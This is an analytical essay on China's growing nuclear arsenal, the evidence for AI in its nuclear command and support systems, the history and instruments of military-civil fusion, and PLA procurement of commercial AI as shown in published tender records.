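# China's military-civil fusion and AI in nuclear deterrence

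## Nuclear deterrence and China's nuclear forces

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese government's policy of integrating the civilian and defence sectors so that technology, talent and capital move between them. One of those technologies is artificial intelligence (AI), which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is building into its weapons, command and operations under a programme it calls intelligentization (智能化). The PLA's nuclear arsenal has also more than doubled since 2019. Some analysts worry that these two developments together make a crisis between China and the United States more likely to turn nuclear.

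### How deterrence works

Deterrence by retaliation works by threatening an attacker with more damage than it is willing to bear. The threat is credible only if the victim can still carry it out after being attacked. Strategists call the opening attack a first strike, especially when it aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons, and the retaliation a second strike. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

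Survivability, the chance that nuclear forces and the means to command them outlast a first strike, is at least as important as the size of the arsenal. Suppose a state has N warheads that can reach its enemy. A share s of them survives the first strike, and a share p of the survivors gets past missile defences, so N × s × p warheads arrive. In an invented example with 100 warheads, 10% survival and half of the survivors getting through, five arrive. Doubling the arsenal raises that to ten, while raising survival from 10% to 40% raises it to twenty. A government that fears for its deterrent can therefore build more warheads, hide or protect what it has, or find ways around the defences. Its rival can lower s with better sensors for finding launchers and lower p with better interceptors.

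The number of warheads that must reach their targets to deter an enemy is a political judgement, and Chinese leaders have historically set it low. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany (Zhang, 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). Scholars call the resulting strategy assured retaliation, the central idea of an older study, *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*. American strategy also aims for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm to the United States by limiting an enemy's retaliatory strike. Washington regards this as prudence, but *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) explains that it has strengthened Beijing's belief that the United States prepares to fight nuclear wars as well as to deter them.

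China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first since its first nuclear test in 1964. Its government repeated that promise in a November 2025 white paper and pledged to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", as Liang (2026) reported in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The United States keeps the option of first use in extreme circumstances.

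No-first-use pledges cannot be verified, and the limits of China's are unclear. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the yearly survey by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) examined Chinese capabilities and military writings for signs of change and found that the policy still appeared to hold in both doctrine and operations, though leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat.

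Launch on warning means firing back after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. Chinese texts call it early-warning counterstrike (预警反击). It appeals most to a state with missiles in silos, because a silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is. Leaders have only minutes to decide, using sensor data alone, and if they launch on a false warning, they start the war they meant to prevent. The posture is compatible with no first use in principle, since the enemy has already fired, but keeping that pledge then depends on the warning being correct.

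The Pentagon believes China is moving toward a launch-on-warning posture, and cites its new silos, quick-firing solid-fuel missiles and early-warning satellites and radars. There is also some evidence from a November 2021 exercise, in which a PLA launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire on the spot. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit had a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues think these signs could just as well mean that China plans to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without formally changing its posture. They also note that the United States and Russia have long been ready to launch on warning, and that both countries insist this is stabilizing.

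"Stabilizing" can mean two things. The first is crisis stability, in which neither side in a crisis gains, or believes it gains, by using nuclear weapons first. If two rivals each keep all their missiles at a few known sites, whoever fires first disarms the other and whoever waits may lose everything, so even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike first. If both move their missiles to submarines that nobody can find, most of that reason disappears.

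Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to respond to the other's forces by building more of its own. The United States is now building Golden Dome, a missile defence with interceptors in space. If China fears that fewer of its warheads would get through, it has a reason to make more, which gives American planners a reason to want more weapons or better defences. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, warns of a three-way race that none of the three countries wants.

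A single decision can affect arms-race stability and crisis stability in opposite ways. China's new silos alarm Washington and so feed the arms race. But as Kristensen and colleagues point out, a larger force could also make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it, and therefore less likely to overreact in a crisis.

### The arsenal in late 2026

China publishes no figures for its nuclear forces, so every public number is an estimate based on satellite images, parades and statements by US officials. The July 2026 FAS survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* puts the stockpile at about 620 warheads. The figure of about 600 that still circulates, including in the summary line of the *Bulletin*'s web page, comes from the previous edition, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives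 620 for January 2026 in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), but two of the same people worked on both estimates, so this is not independent confirmation.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military is the other main source. The edition of 23 December 2025, apparently still the latest, put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and noted slower production than in earlier years, according to Korda's (2026) summary, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The FAS team could reproduce a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so part of its estimate depends on the Pentagon's.

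The July survey divides the 620 warheads as follows.

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles, in silos and on trucks | 475 | 409 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles, on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72, on six submarines | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for systems still entering service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

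The Rocket Force, the branch of the PLA that operates its land-based missiles, accounts for most of the table. Since March 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, each about three kilometres from the next. The 475 launchers include all of these silos, whether or not they hold missiles. The Pentagon says that more than 100 probably do. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. This does not refute the Pentagon's claim, which may rest on other kinds of intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it.

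Around 130 more intercontinental missiles travel on trucks, which are harder to find than silos but easier to destroy once found. The DF-26, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can reach the US bases on Guam. It can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and most of its 300 launchers probably have conventional missions.

China's nuclear-armed submarines and bombers are weaker than its land-based missiles. Its six Type 094 submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards. Their newest missile, the JL-3, can reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters but cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, near the submarines' main base. US officials describe the submarines' patrols as "near-continuous", which allows for gaps. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six at a base or shipyard. The bomber force consists of one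 known brigade of H-6Ns, which lack intercontinental range and carry an air-launched ballistic missile that China first displayed in September 2025.

China stores the large majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, so most of its force is not ready to fire. SIPRI estimates that perhaps 34 warheads at most were with operational forces in January 2026. For comparison, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the US military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads.

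The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Korda calls this increasingly plausible, though China would have to add warheads faster. Growing from 620 to 1,000 would require roughly 75 to 95 new warheads a year, and SIPRI's estimates show an increase of only about 20 during 2025. But the Pentagon's figures imply that China added around 100 a year between 2020 and 2024, so it has apparently managed the necessary rate before.

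Past US forecasts are a reason for caution about projections of China's nuclear arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which proved too high. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number at a little over 200. The Pentagon's projection of 1,500 by 2035 has not appeared in its reports since 2022.

The FAS team estimates that China's existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, but a further 1,000 by 2035 would need new production. Two fast-breeder reactors that China is building at Xiapu, officially for civilian power, could also produce weapons-grade plutonium. The Pentagon asserts that China intends to use them for this purpose. China insists that they are purely civilian, and some outside experts add that such reactors are a very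 inefficient way to make material for bombs. Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint on the build-up than people often assume.

### Why the arsenal is growing

Many in Washington think China is abandoning its old strategy of minimum deterrence. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, called the build-up a "strategic breakout". Other officials and analysts have since argued that China wants parity with the United States, or the means to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. They point to the scale of the build-up, since a force for hitting back at a few cities would not obviously need 320 new silos. They also point to the Pentagon's belief that China is probably pursuing warheads of under 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. The Pentagon considers the DF-26 well suited to carrying them.

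Chinese texts provide some support. According to a comparison Cheng cites, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA doctrinal text, dropped an earlier edition's references to limits on the nuclear force. Beijing's assurances are also hard to test because it has never defined how large a "minimum" force is and has barely acknowledged the silo fields.

Hui Zhang, a nuclear analyst at Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China is applying an old nuclear strategy to a new adversary. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always sized the force against the country they saw as the main threat, which after the 1969 border clashes was the Soviet Union. Once the force could strike back at Soviet cities in the 1980s, China judged it sufficient, stopped adding to it, and stopped producing fissile material. China had next to no capacity to retaliate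 against the United States, which was then almost an ally. As late as 2019, most of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Zhang dates the decision about the scale of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. By then Beijing worried that American weapons aimed at China's missiles, combined with American missile defences, could leave it too little to strike back with. In the terms used earlier, s and p were both falling, and N had been chosen with a different adversary in mind.

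Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current US stockpile, which supports Zhang's view that China is not seeking parity. Cheng also concludes that parity is probably not the goal. Small warheads fit Zhang's reading less well, since China would not need them to retaliate against cities. But according to Zhang, the idea is not new in China, where the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons after 1969 to deter a Soviet invasion.

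Zhang's argument is more doubtful in its prediction that the extent of the build-up will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons (those aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces) Washington chooses to build. In *Risks of Racing*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Tiedens (2026) finds instead that Chinese and Russian threat perception is "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If that is right, American restraint would slow China's build-up less than Zhang's account implies.

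China's nuclear capabilities are much better established than its motive for expanding them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment offers an explanation that fits neither camp well. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Beijing believed perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine US confidence in its overall dominance. A buildup for political effect has no natural stopping point, because its success depends on what Washington believes rather than on how many missiles would survive an attack. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, which should lower confidence in any reading based on Chinese writings, including Zhang's and Cheng's.

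### AI and the evidence for its use

Whatever the motive, the force deters only if Chinese leaders can learn of an attack, make a decision and get orders to the surviving weapons. AI could help or hurt at each step. An AI-enabled nuclear deterrence capability is any use of AI that affects whether a state can detect an attack, decide, survive, retaliate or maintain its weapons. This includes software that advises a commander, as well as uses far from the launch decision, such as software that predicts when a missile part will fail. It also includes an American system for finding Chinese launchers, because such a system affects whether the launchers survive.

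The two kinds of AI that come up most often are image classifiers and large language models. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to identify what a new picture shows, so it can search satellite images for likely missile launchers much faster than human analysts can. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can summarise reports, translate, write code and draft plans. Both make mistakes that can look exactly like correct answers.

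Governments hide most of what they do with nuclear forces, and claims about AI in those forces vary a great deal in what stands behind them. It helps to sort them into three grades:

- Documented use: a contract, a test or an official statement shows it. Even then, a contract proves only that someone ordered a system. It may not work, and a nuclear unit may never receive it.
- Researched use: someone has studied it in a published paper. If engineers at a military university train a classifier to tell real launchers from decoys, they have demonstrated interest and some skill, but the Rocket Force may have nothing of the kind.
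- Inferred use: analysts think it possible, given what the technology can do and what a state would want from it. An intelligence agency's "probably" belongs here too, however good its secret sources may be.

The SIPRI chapter shows how easily these grades can be confused. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly now contributes to many systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the sensors, people, procedures and links by which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. They are more careful about what the AI does there, writing that it is "assumed" to serve mainly in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. That assumption is reasonable for nuclear-armed states in general, but it is an inference and gives no direct evidence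 of what China's Rocket Force has installed.

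## What military-civil fusion is

Commercial companies are the main source of China's innovation in fields such as AI, while state-owned conglomerates build most of its weapons. For decades the two had little to do with each other. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's attempt to change that. It includes moving civilian technology into the armed forces (民参军, or "spin-on") and moving military technology into the civilian economy (军转民, or "spin-off").

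In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) identify two aims. Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the technology and money of the whole economy. It also wants civilian firms to compete for defence contracts, because the state-owned arms makers have long been inefficient.

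Military-civil fusion is a very broad policy, but something must meet two conditions to count as part of it. Chinese authorities must be deliberately joining civilian and defence institutions, and technology, talent or capital must be passing between them. Neither condition depends on what a technology can do.

### From Deng to Xi

Deng Xiaoping mainly wanted the defence sector to help the civilian one. From 1978, his policy of civil-military integration (军民结合) encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Few private companies entered defence work. In the 1990s and 2000s they struggled to raise the capital or build the skills for it, and the PLA kept buying from its usual suppliers. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai suspect that the PLA sometimes did so because of corruption. Their policy brief for the Center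 for a New American Security, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), is the best-known sceptical account of military-civil fusion.

Hu Jintao introduced the present term, 军民融合, in 2007. It differs from Deng's term by one character, which changes the meaning from "combining" to something closer to "melting together". Planners and scholars gradually adopted it. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* (Fritz) shows that use of the older term in academic publications declined as use of the newer one rose.

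The idea became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in 2015, through the five-year plan for 2016–2020, according to *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* (Ho, 2020). According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Military-Civil Fusion*, the Politburo announced a new party body to run it in January 2017, the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission. Xi chairs the commission, and its members lead the most powerful party, state and military organisations, so in principle it can settle disputes that no single ministry could. Kania and Laskai think Xi raised the policy to this level because earlier reforms had stalled, and that it is a sign of weakness in Chinese procurement and research.

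### The instruments

The most basic instrument is procurement reform. Since 2015 the authorities have been setting up public platforms where companies outside the traditional defence industry can find and bid for PLA tenders.

Companies often need a licence as well as a winning bid. Any company that develops or makes advanced weapons systems needs a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, and only around 1,000 private companies held one in 2016. More companies than that were doing military work, since much of it does not require this certificate. The rules Kania and Laskai describe also disqualified companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, which would have excluded many of China's leading technology firms. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 delisted in the United States and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

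Military-civil fusion brings civilian and military researchers together in laboratories and universities. The internet company Baidu and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, set up a joint laboratory that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. The state agency for the defence industry sponsors civilian universities under "joint construction" agreements, and many universities have their own defence laboratories. Several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students or do defence research, and some helped train the PLA's space, cyber and electronic-warfare forces.

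Common standards are probably an important tool of military-civil fusion. If the army and the civilian market use different specifications for the same component, a supplier has to design and test it twice. With one specification, a commercial part can go straight into military equipment.

The investment funds have attracted the most attention abroad. Between 2015 and 2021, Chinese governments and investors created more than 35 funds for companies involved in fusion, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion. Actual spending may differ from this target, since some funds appear not to have spent what they raised and some may have claimed more than they raised. Others may have passed state money back to the state-owned arms makers.

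All of these work mainly through incentives, but mobilisation, which prepares the economy for war, relies on compulsion. On 28 August 2026 China's legislature adopted the first revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law since 2010, which took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes the law's definition of mobilisation, which includes measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". A new provision commits the state to applying advanced technologies in mobilisation and building capabilities "in emerging fields". The April draft, available as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), also referred to making mobilisation more "intelligentized".

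### Why the term has faded

The phrase "military-civil fusion" has become rare in public Chinese documents. Ho noticed that it was missing from the premier's 2020 report to the legislature, after appearing every year since 2014. It was also missing from the five-year plan for 2021–2025. The party's recommendations for that plan referred instead to "unity between the PLA and the people", a phrase that Defense One (2021) traces to Mao's early writings.

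The most common explanation for China's censorship of the term "military-civil fusion" is foreign pressure. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities had promoted fusion with policy documents and trade fairs, then censored the term in 2019 as criticism mounted. Liza Tobin, China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, gave the same explanation in The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024), saying "We made it radioactive." Tobin has some interest in crediting a campaign that her colleagues ran. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear, but they agree with Cheung that the aims of fusion have not changed.

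Officials now usually refer to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力). The "system" is more a process of making civilian, security and military planning serve the same national goals than an organisation. Cheung cites researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who define "capabilities" as the ability to organise and use the country's strategic resources for those goals. In practice the idea covers national laboratories, emerging technologies, the defence industry, strategic reserves and preparation for war. It is therefore wider than fusion, which mainly concerns the relationship between the civilian and defence economies.

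Cheung calls the integrated system a "successor" to fusion, while Chinese military academics treat it as fusion's goal (Huang and Ma 2019, *一体化的国家战略体系和能力构成与构建研究*). The chronology favours the academics, since Xi first proposed the integrated system on 20 June 2017, at the first meeting of the fusion commission, and called for both together in his speech to the party congress that October, quoted in War on the Rocks. Chinese state media seldom mentioned the new phrase until 2022, but Cheung counted 127 articles using it in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates. The integrated system is very similar to fusion, but more ambitious and less publicised. According to a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, the fusion commission is in charge of it too.

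Hou Changling, a Rocket Force officer and one of the military delegates who heard Xi's speech, said that integration was highly relevant to his service's strategic capabilities and combat preparations. This is a rare public link between the policy and the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. However, Hou was responding to his leader's speech, and he spoke very generally and did not name any technology.

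The plan for 2026–2030, published on 13 March 2026, follows the same pattern. Chapter 56 of the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, is about the integrated national strategic system and never uses the phrase 军民融合, but it keeps most of the old programme. The government promises a "green channel" to speed frontier civilian technology into military use, common military and civilian standards, better procurement management, major infrastructure that meets defence requirements, and faster development of mobilisation capacity.

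The word for "fusion" (融合) still appears in the chapter, but it now applies to "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for advanced industry, and a matching new kind of combat power. English readers could easily miss this because Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, a full translation, renders the word as "integration". The translation also omits "green" before "channel".

Chapter 56 mentions neither AI nor nuclear weapons. Chapter 55 contains the government's promises to strengthen its "strategic deterrence forces", which include the nuclear arsenal, and to build an intelligentized military. Neither chapter connects the deterrence forces to civilian suppliers. The plan is good evidence that fusion continues under another name, but not that civilian AI is reaching nuclear units.

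### Dual-use technology, legal duties and the American model

Military-civil fusion is something a government does, though people often use the term as a synonym for dual-use technology. A satellite camera or a language model is dual-use because of what it can do, regardless of who made it or where, and China could have plenty of dual-use technology without fusion. The confusion has had practical effects. In May 2020 the Trump administration restricted visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities linked to fusion, which it defined as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general, much of which happens without any link to fusion. US law also defines a "military-civil fusion contributor", and its definition need not match Chinese usage.

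Some people also confuse fusion with a legal duty to share technology. Mike Pence, then US vice-president, said that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said they must do so "under penalty of law".

Kania and Laskai looked for such a law and found none. The investor Peter Thiel had pointed to a constitutional amendment, but this was apparently a 2017 change to the Communist Party's constitution. That document binds only party members and merely lists fusion among the party's strategies. China's legislature had considered a dedicated law since 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a fusion law was holding the policy back. The 2015 National Security Law requires companies to safeguard national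 security. Officials could stretch that duty to cover help with defence technology, but the law does not explicitly require such help.

The revised mobilisation law has strengthened the case that firms can be legally compelled to cooperate since Kania and Laskai wrote in January 2021. Article 9 of the April draft requires organisations and citizens to complete mobilisation preparations in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state orders mobilisation. CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* interprets the adopted version as binding private companies in the same way. The 2010 law already let the state requisition private property. The new one adds expropriation, which the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, takes to mean broader control over civilian firms, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The institute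 also thinks Beijing could invoke the law short of war. Special measures must meet a test of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness" (Datenna, 2026), but China's courts are not independent enough to enforce it against the party.

So Pence and Pompeo were probably wrong about ordinary peacetime business, but a company that refused during a national mobilisation would be breaking the law. Even in peacetime, the government has ways to make a company hand over a particular technology without citing any law.

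The United States also relies on civilian companies for its defence. Its government worked with private industry on the integrated circuit, the internet, GPS and stealth, and Amazon and Microsoft have competed for Pentagon cloud-computing work. Chinese scholars call this military-civil fusion (军民融合) too, and many think the United States has achieved the highest level of it. China has copied parts of the American system directly. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, set up a "rapid-response small group" in the technology hub of Shenzhen to find commercial technology for military use. The group's mission resembles that of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

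The Chinese and American systems differ most in the relationship between companies and the state. China has a central party commission for military-civil fusion, party committees inside private companies, and a defence market that state-owned firms dominate. An American company can more easily refuse, complain to the press or go to court. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and continued to seek other defence work. The difference is one of degree, because Washington can also compel companies to prioritise defence orders under the Defense Production Act. Kania and Laskai think legal protection helps the American system, because companies share more when they do not fear that the government or a state-owned rival will take their technology.

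### Four test cases

Deng wanted state-owned arms makers to sell civilian products, and this practice, known as spin-off, is still part of military-civil fusion. Because spin-off moves technology from the military to civilian use, it is not evidence that the PLA is getting anything from civilian companies.

A private company that wins a PLA tender fits the definition much better, because a civilian firm is selling its technology to the military, as the procurement reforms are meant to make happen. It is harder to tell whether the policy led to the sale. McFaul and colleagues found many companies with no reported state ownership among the PLA's AI suppliers, but could not tell whether fusion had brought them in. They may have become suppliers anyway, since armed forces everywhere buy from private companies and military contracts in China can pay better than civilian ones.

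How well the term "military-civil fusion" fits a university's defence laboratory depends on the university. Tsinghua, often called China's MIT, is a civilian institution that does classified military research, so its defence work is fusion in the full sense. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, were by contrast part of the defence sector well before Xi's reforms. In either case the term applies only to the defence work, so it doesn't cover, for example, a Tsinghua medical researcher with no military funding.

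The fourth case is an open-weight model, meaning an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a PLA unit downloads one and uses it to summarise reports, without any contact with the developer. This is military use of a dual-use technology but not, by itself, military-civil fusion, because it does not join civilian and military institutions together. The PLA could do the same with an American open-weight model, and could continue even if Beijing abolished every fusion programme. It would count as fusion if the state had funded the model partly for military use, or if the PLA hired a private contractor to adapt it, though in the second case only the contractor would be taking part in fusion.

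The case matters because a lot of AI now spreads this way. If every download counted as fusion, the policy would look far more effective than it is, and any developer of an open-weight model would count as a military supplier. But a definition limited to formal contracts would miss a route by which the PLA may get very capable software for free.

### A working system or an aspiration?

Many American officials and officers describe fusion as a whole-of-nation system that is already working. In *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a US Marine Corps paper, Lee (2025) credits fusion with speeding up the PLA's modernisation. General Joseph Dunford, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Google's work in China, even with civilian partners, at least indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

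The best argument for this view is the party's power over companies, rather than the law. A Chinese company that displeases the party has no independent court to protect it. The state also influences the company's financing, and the company may have a party committee inside it. Fusion has also produced results in some industries. Even Kania and Laskai list commercial drones, robotics, small satellites and launch vehicles as areas of success.

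In general, though, Kania and Laskai consider fusion "primarily aspirational". They cite Chinese experts' estimates that only 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. State-owned arms makers protect their monopolies, commercial work is often more profitable, and licences and secrecy rules are burdensome. Coercion does not solve these problems. It may secure a single invention, but a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and the state cannot run such a network by threats. Companies can also resist. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it eventually handed the data over as paper printouts.

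Those examples are at least five years old, and Xi has been tightening the party's hold on private companies, but more recent evidence suggests that the problems persist. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, points out that governments do not keep announcing the same reform if it has worked. The PLA's own newspaper reported in 2019 that fusion was slow or stalled in some regions, and in 2025 the authorities were still trying to improve the certification of suppliers. Tang sees the new "green channel" as an exceptional measure and a hint that civilian companies still face obstacles.

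Drones are an even more striking example. China has about 70% of the world's production capacity, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, Domino Theory reported. A Beijing defence think tank attributed most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. These analysts may have been arguing for more government action, which would give them a reason to stress the problem. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilian industry is already at the army's disposal.

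The sceptics' case has weakened in one respect. McFaul and colleagues found that private companies played a substantial role in the PLA's AI purchases in 2023 and 2024, although state-owned firms and established defence institutes still led. This finding is not directly comparable with the 2% estimate, which measured the share of all private high-tech companies that did defence work. An army can get a lot of useful technology from a very small share of its country's companies. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, Kania herself called fusion a "consequential component" of China's strategy. That is compatible with the earlier brief, because a badly implemented policy can still matter.

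The sceptics seem more accurate about how the system works from day to day, and the alarmed officials about what Beijing could do to a particular company if it wanted something badly enough. The average level of participation may not be a good guide to the nuclear forces. The Rocket Force needs few suppliers and could probably get priority over other customers, so it could obtain AI even if fusion works poorly elsewhere. But nuclear work is so secret that private companies probably face the highest barriers there. General facts about fusion are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

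Beijing rejects foreign criticism of fusion. Foreign Affairs' *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?* quotes US officials calling it a "malign agenda" and a "global security threat". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that the strategy was entirely above-board, according to Defense One, and the Chinese government has accused Washington of hypocrisy for condemning what the US also does. After the mobilisation law drew criticism in 2026, the state-backed *Global Times* blamed "Western figures who make a living by hyping the so-called 'China threat'".

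The charge of hypocrisy is a fair reply to anyone who objects to armies using civilian technology at all, but not to the narrower complaint that Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse. The claim to be above-board would also be more convincing if the authorities had not censored the policy's name. Cheung thinks they learned from the foreign reaction that openness has drawbacks, and expects them to publish few if any documents on the integrated system.

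## How commercial AI reaches the Chinese military

Beijing has become secretive about its military-civil fusion policy, but the PLA still has to tell companies what it wants to buy. The thousands of tenders and contract awards it publishes are the best public evidence of how commercial AI reaches the armed forces. *Harnessed Lightning*, an early study of the subject published by CSET in 2021, noted that most analyses of military AI dealt with future aspirations rather than present capabilities, particularly for China. Researchers have since assembled much larger collections of procurement records.

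The records cover one channel, open tenders, fairly well. Commercial AI also reaches the PLA through subcontracts under the state arms makers, university laboratories, open-weight models that contractors adapt, and purchases of data and imagery, but there is less evidence on these channels.

### Open tenders

A PLA unit posts a request describing what it wants, companies bid, and the unit then publishes a notice naming the winner and usually the price. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from January 2023 to December 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won at least two, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations.

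Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners are nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and CETC won 90, while only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more.

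| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is calculated from the total value, the average and the share of contracts without a price. On these numbers, nontraditional vendors won almost half of the repeat winners' contracts but only 26% of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises received 63%. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) cites the CSET study as evidence that private firms are "doing most of the delivering", which is too strong a claim, at least for the work in this dataset.

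The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Most are probably well below that, since a few large awards raise the average. One CETC institute in Nanjing, for example, won $5.1 million for a big-data system. A quarter of a million dollars can pay for a software module, a study, a simulator or some small drones, but not for a new missile or a region-wide command network. Northwestern Polytechnical University received about $167,000 to develop a "multimodal human-machine integrated intelligent decision control system", presumably a prototype, given the price.

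The total is a poor guide to how much China spends on military AI. It leaves out classified contracts, the 767 notices without a price, and probably most of the AI inside large weapons programmes. Price is also a poor measure of how much a piece of software matters, because the PLA can copy a good target-recognition program to a thousand units at little extra cost. A company that does well on a small public contract may then get bigger ones by private invitation, which is one reason so many companies bid.

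The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues describe this as a 16% rise, but the increase in their counts is 20%. The value of the awards rose by 12.5%. Because the dataset is missing some contracts from January to April 2023, only these two eight-month periods can be compared, which is a weak basis for claims about a trend.

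In this dataset, "AI-related" is a broad category that includes hardware that might support AI and the collection and labelling of data. Terms such as "server", "data" and "simulation" could mark a project title as AI-related, but a language model also assessed each notice and a person settled disagreements. One of the contracts counted is for a simulator of a drone's ground controls.

The category "nontraditional vendor" is loose because it relies on what companies say about themselves. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won contracts for work including speech translation and decision support. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until its sale in 2021, after which iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners. McFaul and colleagues think many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

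They do not claim that fusion caused the pattern they found. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was raising the policy's status. But China's technology industry as a whole was growing quickly in those years, so many of these companies might have existed anyway.

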